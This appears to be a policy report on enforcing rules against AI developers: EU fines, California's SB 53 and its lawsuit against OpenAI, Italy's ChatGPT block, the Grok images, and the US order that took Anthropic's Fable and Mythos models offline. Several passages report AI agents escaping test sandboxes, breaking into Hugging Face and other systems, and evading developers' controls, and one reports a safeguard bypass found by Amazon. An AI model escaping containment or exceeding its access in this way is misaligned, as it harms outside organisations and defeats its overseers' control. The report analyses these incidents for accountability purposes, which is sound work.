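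The public record so far shows that American pressure did not stop the Commission from imposing six fines in fifteen months. Pressure probably contributed to the long delay over Google, given the Financial Times report and the comparison with Apple and Meta, though no public document proves this. It is much less certain that pressure made the fines smaller.

### What would carry over to a case under the AI Act?

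The same institution would decide on fines under the AI Act, and it has described its approach to AI developers in similar terms, as a "constructive dialogue". If the first AI Act fine resembled the DMA fines, which were between 0.12 and 0.15 percent of worldwide turnover, it would be far too small to deter. The hypothetical developer that gained $154 million by skipping a safety test, with a turnover of $20 billion, would pay between $24 million and $30 million. A fine of about 1 percent of turnover, like the one over advertising technology, would be nearly $200 million, and would deter the developer only if the chance of punishment were at least 78 percent.

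Modest fines would also be a riskier strategy in cases about models, because the Commission cannot back them with penalties that grow daily. If a model provider pays a small fine and changes nothing, the Commission has to open a new case or move to restrict the model.

It would also be harder to tell whether the company had complied, because outsiders cannot inspect an AI laboratory's sandbox as easily as they can check Google's search results. Anyone can search for a hotel and see whose results Google puts first, and rivals like GetYourGuide have a strong incentive to complain.

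American objections might be weaker in an AI safety case. The DMA's gatekeepers are mostly American, which helps Trump present the law as an attack on successful foreign companies, whereas the AI Act also covers European and Asian developers. A case about the July break-in would concern an attack on another company, which the California lawsuit and several American inquiries also address. Trump would find it awkward to call a European penalty robbery while his own agencies are investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. He could still object that only the United States should punish American AI companies.

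Europe's dependence on American AI models, however, gives the Commission a reason to hold back. Europeans can keep using Google's search engine while the company fights over the layout of its search page. But if a leading AI model disappeared from the European market, businesses that had built products on it would suffer at once, and European security teams would lose tools that attackers elsewhere might still have. The Commission would have to accept that harm if it withdrew a model itself.

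Developers are unlikely to leave the EU voluntarily. The Centre for European Reform (2025) observed that large technology firms had threatened to hold back important products from the EU but had been reluctant to do so, probably because it is their largest foreign market. It also noted that Apple's delay of its AI features there had made little difference. The Centre was writing in January 2025, and losing the most capable models would matter more now. But for developers, leaving would still mean giving up a great deal of revenue to avoid a fine of at most 3 percent of turnover.

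The US government doesn't lose that revenue, and it showed with its June 2026 order to Anthropic that it can cut off European customers. A similar order, or a quiet threat of one, would put more pressure on the Commission than a tariff, which mostly hurts exporters and takes months of hearings to impose. The Commission can limit the damage its own sanctions do to European customers by choosing fines or orders to improve testing, which leave a model on sale, but it can't control how the US government retaliates.

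## What can American states do without federal backing?

A state attorney general can investigate a frontier developer or take it to court without federal permission. A US president can threaten Brussels with tariffs and dismiss a federal trade commissioner, but he cannot dismiss a state attorney general. California has gone furthest. It passed the first American law on frontier models in 2025, and in November 2026 it sued OpenAI under two much older laws over how the company tests its models.

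### What the three state laws punish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a different AI safety bill, according to the law firm O’Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company has to:

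- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- follow that plan
- publish a report when it releases a new model
- tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days
- avoid false or misleading statements about these risks

The attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation, and nobody else can sue for these penalties.

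Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires very little. He said a company has to adopt "a voluntary safety plan" of its choice and be honest about it. Johnston is a campaigner, but his description is roughly right. The state can punish a developer for breaking its plan, but this hardly constrains a developer whose plan promises little. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost provisions on safety and liability after the technology industry lobbied against them.

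New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident and let the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, mainly over missing reports and false statements. Illinois followed in 2026 with Senate Bill 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

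All three laws mostly punish developers for failing to publish, report or tell the truth. A developer could run a reckless test without breaking any of them if its own plan allowed the test and it reported honestly. This approach is reasonable, because legislators who don't yet know what a safe test looks like can still require companies to report tests that go wrong. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that governments know much less about AI than the companies do, and that reports of real incidents help close the gap. But an attorney general who enforces such a law will often be accusing a company of bad paperwork, and Parker would expect moral condemnation to persuade few people in that kind of case.

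### An accusation and a gap

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI said it had complied. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public case seems to have followed.

Investigations are normally confidential at this stage. OpenAI would know if the state were investigating it, but its rivals would not. If companies mainly learn from what happens to others, as the American paper mills did, a secret investigation deters only the company being investigated.

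The July break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test of the law. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The wording of the law explains why. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident it lists involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and the break-in injured nobody. The remaining kind involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's agents did this. LawAI thought it "far from clear" whether the break-in triggered the reporting duty in any of the three state laws. Snow's view carries weight because his office receives the reports, but no court has ruled on the question.

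Later that month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, pointed out that OpenAI had opposed the law. The company may well have changed its mind after the break-in. But asking for a new duty also implies that the existing law doesn't contain it, which suited a company that might have to defend itself in court.

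On 4 September the legislators who wrote the three laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading AI companies to agree among themselves on a pace of development and to let outsiders verify that they kept to it. They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could currently act, though they still wanted governments to act.

### How California investigated OpenAI

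State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI grew out of one, so when it wanted to restructure, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the plan for a year and a half. In October 2025 his office announced that OpenAI had agreed to use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, put safety first and stay in California (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Bonta obtained the safety commitment without using an AI law. The promise to stay also weakens any threat by OpenAI to leave, which large employers often make in disputes with a state.

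California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Then, at the end of September 2026, he subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents at the company (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He said that AI companies have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing.

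Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the lawsuit. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents. OpenAI denies this and says it briefed his office several times, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can give many briefings and still hold back the documents that would let an investigator check them.

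Bonta sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks after the subpoena. A lawsuit lets each side demand documents and sworn testimony from the other before trial, under a judge's supervision. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this process could produce a fuller account of what happened in July. The case would have to last long enough for that, and much of the evidence may stay private if OpenAI settles early.

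### What Bonta alleges

Bonta blames decisions by people at OpenAI, rather than "rogue" agents, for the attack, which he calls "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

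He also says that OpenAI's agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that some may have been minor.

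The state makes two legal claims. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke this law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. To prove deception, the state can compare those assurances with the company's logs. Consumer protection lawyers are familiar with this kind of case.

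The public nuisance claim is bolder. A public nuisance harms a whole community or many people, as when a factory fills a town with smoke. California argues that unsafe testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the tests' social value. If a court agreed, dangerous testing would itself be unlawful in California, even if the developer had published and reported everything correctly.

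Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond factories. California's courts held paint companies liable for lead paint in people's homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it thought nuisance law was the wrong way to regulate products. OpenAI could make a similar argument and add that most of the public has so far suffered no harm from its tests.

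### Why the injunction matters more than the penalty

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation (the charity) and OpenAI Group PBC (the business). If each of the 80 incidents counts as one violation, the total is 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000. That is less than 0.3 percent of what the hypothetical developer discussed earlier gained by skipping a safety test.

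The total depends on what the court counts.

| One violation is | Number | Maximum from two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| a loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| an agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | about 700 | $3.5 million |
| a recorded action during that attack | about 17,600 | $88 million |
| a customer whom OpenAI misled (invented number) | 1 million | $5 billion |

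California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement, so the last row is conceivable. But $2,500 is the maximum per violation, and a judge would probably set a much lower amount if there were millions of violations.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money that people and organisations lost and to surrender the profits from its misconduct. Those profits could be large but are hard to identify. The July test earned OpenAI nothing directly, so the state would have to show that careless testing brought products to market sooner and estimate what the extra time was worth. OpenAI would have the best information about that value and a strong incentive to dispute the state's estimate.

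An injunction could therefore affect OpenAI more than any of the payments. Ho told Myrow that a judge could order the company to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so such an order could control the tests themselves. The European Commission has no comparable control over an experiment in California.

The judge would then have to decide what counts as an adequate sandbox and find someone competent to inspect it. A detailed order might also be out of date within months. A general one, such as an order to test safely, would leave OpenAI and the state to argue over its meaning.

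### Why sue under older laws?

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta could still invoke SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of the safety plan that OpenAI had to publish, breaking them would also violate SB 53.

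Snow's testimony is the best evidence of why Bonta preferred the older laws. Snow, an official of the same state, had said publicly that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, and OpenAI's lawyers would have quoted him in their first filing.

The remedies probably mattered too. Bonta gave up a larger penalty by using the Unfair Competition Law, since SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, 400 times that law's maximum. But the Unfair Competition Law let him ask a judge to change how OpenAI works, whereas SB 53's sanction for breaking a safety plan is a fine.

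Older laws, such as bans on deceiving customers, are also harder to challenge because they have been tested in court many times. Newer laws are already facing lawsuits. According to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to stop California from enforcing a law that makes developers disclose what data they train on, and it brought a similar constitutional challenge against Colorado's AI law in April 2026. SB 53 also makes companies publish information, so a developer might challenge it on the same grounds.

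The drawback is that companies learn less about their duties in advance. A developer can read SB 53 to see what it has to file, but it will learn how secure a sandbox must be to avoid becoming a public nuisance only when a judge decides. California may fill that gap with new legislation. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that, two days after Bonta sued, the state published recommendations for safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

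### Has California singled out OpenAI?

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the two August reports and said OpenAI had also notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

This is partly true. Anthropic is also based in San Francisco, and in July it disclosed that its models had broken out of test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. Bonta has not announced a lawsuit against Anthropic, but he has pursued other developers. In January he opened an investigation into sexual images that people made with xAI's model, Grok, without the consent of those depicted.

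To distinguish OpenAI from the other companies, Bonta can point to the more than 80 losses of control it reported and to his accusations that it deceived the public and withheld evidence. OpenAI can fairly reply that the state has that number only because OpenAI counted the incidents and disclosed the total. If the company that counts most carefully becomes the easiest to sue, others may count less. A court could reduce that risk by treating honest disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty.

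OpenAI will also find it harder to deny that anything went wrong, or to dismiss an attack on another company as a technicality. The company has called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, and has promised to invest significantly more in safeguards. It can still deny that it broke the law.

California Attorney General Bonta promoted his lawsuit against OpenAI in his 22 November newsletter, writing that the company had "disregarded red flags" (Reuters, *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*). The case had not yet gone beyond allegations.

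### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

When California sued, at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users. Florida filed the first of these suits in June, accusing OpenAI and Sam Altman of aggressively marketing ChatGPT, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

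According to the Associated Press, the states allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. They say the chatbot appears agreeable and compassionate while preying on teenagers and other vulnerable people. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

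These cases are politically easier than California's. They involve families who can describe what happened to them, and few politicians of either party want to defend a company accused of harming children. Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat. Every state also has ChatGPT users, so every attorney general has residents to protect. Florida would find it harder to justify policing a test that OpenAI ran in California.

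Proof may be more difficult, because a suicide usually has several causes and OpenAI can argue that millions of people use ChatGPT without coming to harm. The states can avoid some of that dispute by concentrating on deception. They would then have to show that OpenAI misled customers about the risks, which is easier than proving that a conversation caused a death.

If the states win, OpenAI may have to change how ChatGPT treats children or warn its users more clearly. It could do both and still test its next model in an insecure sandbox, so the eight lawsuits give it little reason to change the conduct that California is challenging.

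### Can Washington stop the states?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", a conflicting state law. Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all, and in 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws about AI and automated decisions. California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to congressional leaders several times to oppose it. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a larger bill.

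President Trump then tried to achieve something similar by executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the state laws it considered most burdensome, and states with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. Finally, he asked for a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

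An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, so it cannot cancel a state law. To block a state law, the task force has to persuade a judge that it conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law. Even so, a small state might drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or protect its broadband funding. California is less likely to back down. Bonta's office says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI (California Attorney General's Office).

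Congress does not appear to have overridden the state laws by late November 2026, when California was recommending new ones. A simple ban on state laws is less likely after the midterms, because Democrats will control both chambers from January.

Congress could still ban state AI laws as part of a bargain. Bonta and attorneys general from both parties have asked Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, and OpenAI has suggested that the state laws could become the template for a national standard. Companies may accept stricter federal rules if they no longer have to deal with fifty states. The attorneys general would have to ask who would enforce those rules. If only the Federal Trade Commission did, enforcement could become weaker even under a stronger law, because the president can now dismiss the commission's members at will.

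The older laws also give the states some protection against a federal ban on state AI laws. Such a ban would plainly cover SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law applies to every business in California. To block its use against AI companies, Congress would have to exempt them from states' ordinary consumer protection laws, which is much harder to justify to voters.

The states have no substitute for some federal powers. Only federal prosecutors can charge someone with the federal crime of unauthorised access to a computer. States also don't control exports or negotiate with foreign governments, and a state attorney general cannot compel the national security agencies to share what they know about a model.

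### Who backs an elected attorney general?

Most state attorneys general are elected, so a governor who dislikes a case can criticise it but usually cannot remove the attorney general who brought it. An appointed regulator who takes on a powerful company depends on the politicians who made the appointment, and the company can appeal to them, as the campaign against Allan Fels in Australia shows. A similar campaign against California's attorney general would have to persuade several million voters, and most Americans think AI is developing too fast.

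Bonta can also speak more freely than Michael Pertschuk could during the Federal Trade Commission's proceeding on children's advertising. Bonta can accuse OpenAI in a newsletter because he is a party to the case and a judge will decide it.

But Bonta also depends on the state legislature, which sets his budget and writes the laws he enforces, and California's finances depend heavily on AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital for the industry in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Legislators who want to spend that surplus have a reason to hope the lawsuit ends quickly. The complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta, and OpenAI can afford to hire far more.

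An elected enforcer also has reasons to sue that are unrelated to safety. A case against an unpopular company brings publicity, and attorneys general often run for higher office. Bonta opened his investigation before California's attorney general election on 3 November and sued after it, so he was not suing to win votes that day, although the investigation may have helped him. A judge can dismiss a weak case, but by then the company will have paid its lawyers and answered months of questions. Because OpenAI sells the same models everywhere, the judge's orders may also affect people in other states, who had no vote on who brought the case.

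When several states pursue a company, one attorney general can continue if another gives up. Fifteen states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, so a settlement with California would not end the matter. The company would have to satisfy each state separately or persuade Congress to stop them all. The attorney general whom California voters chose in November will serve until January 2031, which probably leaves enough time to reach a judgment in California's own case before a successor could drop it.

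## What happens when a government takes an AI system off the market?

A government that blocks an AI system, or makes its developer withdraw it, can hurt the company within a day, whereas California's case against OpenAI may take years to reach a judgment. Political backing differed in three such government actions. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, and the country's deputy prime minister attacked the decision. In January 2026 several governments acted over sexual images that people had made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Britain's prime minister publicly urged the regulator on. In June 2026 the White House itself decided to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models.

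### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT was four months old. Ten days earlier, a software fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details.

The Garante also complained that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and that ChatGPT made false statements about real people. It saw no legal ground for training a model on the data. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but nothing stopped younger children from signing up.

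The order's legal basis was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The order did not mention withdrawing a product, but OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it blocked Italian users within about a day.

Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate and hypocritical, arguing that practically every online service raises privacy questions. He could do little more than complain, because Parliament elects the Garante's four board members for a single seven-year term and EU law forbids governments from instructing them.

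The Garante's president had issued the order under an urgent procedure, without first hearing OpenAI. The two sides then talked, and on 12 April the Garante published a list of what OpenAI had to do, mostly by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block. By then OpenAI had:

- explained on its website what data it used for training
- given Europeans a form for objecting to that use
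- asked Italian users to confirm their age
- let people everywhere turn off their chat history, which kept new conversations out of training

These changes were real but modest. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements about a person, so it offered to delete the information instead. An eleven-year-old could also get past the age check by entering a false date of birth.

The Garante finished its investigation in late 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for not reporting the March leak. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, and appealed. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The authority therefore gained more from the four-week restriction than from the fine, which took over a year and a half to impose.

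OpenAI may have given way because it was worried about the rest of the EU, where the same privacy law applies. Within two weeks of the order, Europe's data protection authorities had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. The Garante lacked support from a leading minister at home, but it had a strong statute, and regulators in other countries might have copied it. OpenAI was also a young company that wanted to look responsible, and it might fight harder today.

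### Grok and the sexual images

In early January 2026, users of X were asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to make them appear nearly naked. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. That day, X limited image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims.

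Indonesia's communications regulator blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia's did the same the next day. The Philippines followed. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act. Two days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers, and that it would stop generating such images in places where they were illegal.

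Political leaders strongly supported the regulators. Prime Minister Keir Starmer called the images disgusting and said Ofcom had his full support. His technology secretary promised to back Ofcom even if it sought to block X, which requires a court's approval. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor, and a Republican member of Congress threatened to seek sanctions against Britain if it blocked the platform. Starmer did not back down. Without that support, a regulator would have found such threats much harder to withstand.

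It is unclear which measure persuaded X. California's attorney general opened his own investigation on the day X made its larger concession, and X also faced lost users, angry advertisers and possible criminal cases. The timing suggests the combination mattered. The countries that had blocked Grok restored it between late January and 1 February, after X promised further safeguards.

Those safeguards only partly worked. When Reuters reporters tested Grok in early February, it still produced sexualised images in response to most of their requests, even when the reporters said the person shown had not consented. Governments that lift a block in return for promises need a way to check the product afterwards.

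The formal cases were slow despite political support. The European Commission had fined X in December for other breaches, and on 26 January it opened an investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act. It had imposed no fine in that case by the end of July, and it is unclear whether Ofcom has finished its own investigation. Starmer's support also could not extend the statute Ofcom enforces, which covers X as a social network but is poorly suited to stand-alone chatbots. The most durable result may be the AI Act's new ban on systems that make such images.

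### How Anthropic's models went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that would use it to defend their software. Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that his researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

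*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the matter during a call about something else and that officials then referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) instead cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

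On Friday 12 June, senior officials met to discuss the problem. An Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models worldwide.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites an export control expert who said the department had never used that power before. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees.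 The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the only way to comply immediately was to disable the models for everyone.

Lutnick did not have to show that Anthropic had broken a rule, as he would for an ordinary sanction. He only had to regard the models as a technology that needed control. But customers use Fable through a remote connection and never receive the model itself, and several experts told Reuters that export rules do not cover remote access. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

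### Five reasons for one order

The letter's stated reason was a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Officials gave reporters at least four more:

- Anthropic would not repair the weakness that Amazon had found.
- A group linked to China might already have gained access, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.
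- The government needed time to strengthen its own systems against models this capable, an official told Axios.
- Anthropic had not accounted for everyone who had received Mythos, according to a Washington Post report in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*.

All five reasons could be sincere, since a large government contains people with different worries. But each calls for a different remedy. Anthropic could repair a safeguard or hand over a list of customers, but it could do nothing about the security of the government's own computers. The company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. An order with vague reasons makes it hard for a company to know when it has done enough.

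Anthropic also said that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Mythos that nobody had explained what evidence the suspicion was based on.

### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration issued the order reluctantly, and only after Amodei refused. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) reports that a senior official claimed they had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

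Anthropic described a sudden ultimatum. In three calls that Friday, Amodei argued that the weakness was narrow and that people could get the same help from other models. Officials told Cai and Haslett that they could not reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic's spokesperson called this "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes.

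In both accounts, the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and Anthropic argued instead of doing so. They differ over whether that was a reasonable response to a request that came with little evidence and a 90-minute deadline. The government did try persuasion first, which is the bottom level of the enforcement pyramid. But by Anthropic's account, it went from the first call to the harshest available measure in less than four and a half hours, without trying any step in between.

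In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no company can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. It accepted that the government should be able to block releases, but only under a statute.

### The quarrel before the order

Anthropic and the administration had been in dispute for months. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that, according to Herrera and Nolan, no American company had received before. Anthropic sued. A federal judge blocked parts of the designation the same month, and the government appealed.

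People who knew this history had reason to suspect that the order was revenge. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the government was using the law to attack Anthropic or being extremely cautious about national security. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

The Spokesman-Review's account supports a less personal explanation. Some weeks before the order, Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and they approved it. The company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Officials said Anthropic took days to name the additional recipients, and that the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) then pushed for export controls while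 others in the government resisted. A person close to Anthropic said it had withheld nothing and had cut off the Korean firm quickly.

Two White House officials said that officials were already considering the measure before Amazon called, for a reason unrelated to the Pentagon contract. But the two spoke anonymously and had an interest in making the order look justified. One of them also said, in the newspaper's summary, that the dispute had united rival officials against "a common enemy: Anthropic". Security concerns and hostility may both have played a part, and a court would struggle to separate them.

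### Who checked the technical evidence?

A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". The government published no analysis, so outsiders cannot tell what the NSA examined or concluded. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), the NSA had pushed for the controls but was using Mythos itself, and the order cut off its access.

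The Commerce Department has its own center for testing AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Days after an executive order of 2 June on advanced AI, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic later said CAISI's researchers had tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, experts in the department that ordered the shutdown thought well of the product, although the only public source for their opinion is Anthropic, the company they were testing.

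Anthropic repeated Amazon's work with other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same software flaws. It also reported that all eight models it tried could produce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic showed the report, thought the response was "way out of line" with its contents. About 80 security experts asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it took good tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind.

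This is fairly good evidence that the weakness Amazon found was minor, but the order may still have been justified. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and an official who expects larger gaps to follow might reasonably worry about a small one in the safeguards of such a model. The tests of Fable's safeguards are also irrelevant to the complaint about who had received Mythos.

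One official also said Anthropic had not complied with the voluntary testing system in the June executive order. Trump had signed that order only ten days earlier, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, and officials still had seven weeks to design the process. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

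### How the order ended

Anthropic chose to negotiate. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the company sent technical staff to Washington and Amodei took a less active role in the talks, which reduced the friction. On 26 June Lutnick allowed about 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day, 19 days after switching it off.

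Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique Amazon found more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised to:

- give the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards
- report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly
- provide staff and computing power for government research
- work with other developers on a common way to judge how serious a bypass is

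The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. And it would do little to remove the danger if that was as grave as the government had claimed. Anthropic expects people to find further ways around Fable's safeguards, so closing one gap would hardly keep out a determined intelligence service. Either the weakness mattered less than officials had said, or they cared more about the promises of access and cooperation. Lutnick's public explanation slightly supports the second reading, since he wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

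The government may also have reserved the right to restore the controls. According to Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site, Lutnick's letter allowed him to do so if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Noqta is a weak source for the contents of an American official's letter, but nothing in the settlement prevented another order on the same legal basis.

### The three cases compared

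| | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Grok, 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | EU privacy law | National communications laws; the Online Safety Act; the Digital Services Act | A power over emerging technologies that the Commerce Department had never used |
| Political backing | Open criticism from the deputy prime minister | Strong and public, including Britain's prime minister | Decision by the White House |
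| Speed of compliance | Italian users blocked in about a day; most required changes in four weeks | First limits within days; wider limits two days after Ofcom opened its case | Both models offline in under five hours |
| Lasting change | Privacy notices, an objection form, basic age checks | Partly effective limits on editing images of real people; a new EU ban | A new filter; earlier government access to new models |
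| Court review | Rome court annulled the later fine | Blocks ended before any known ruling | Order ended before any known ruling |

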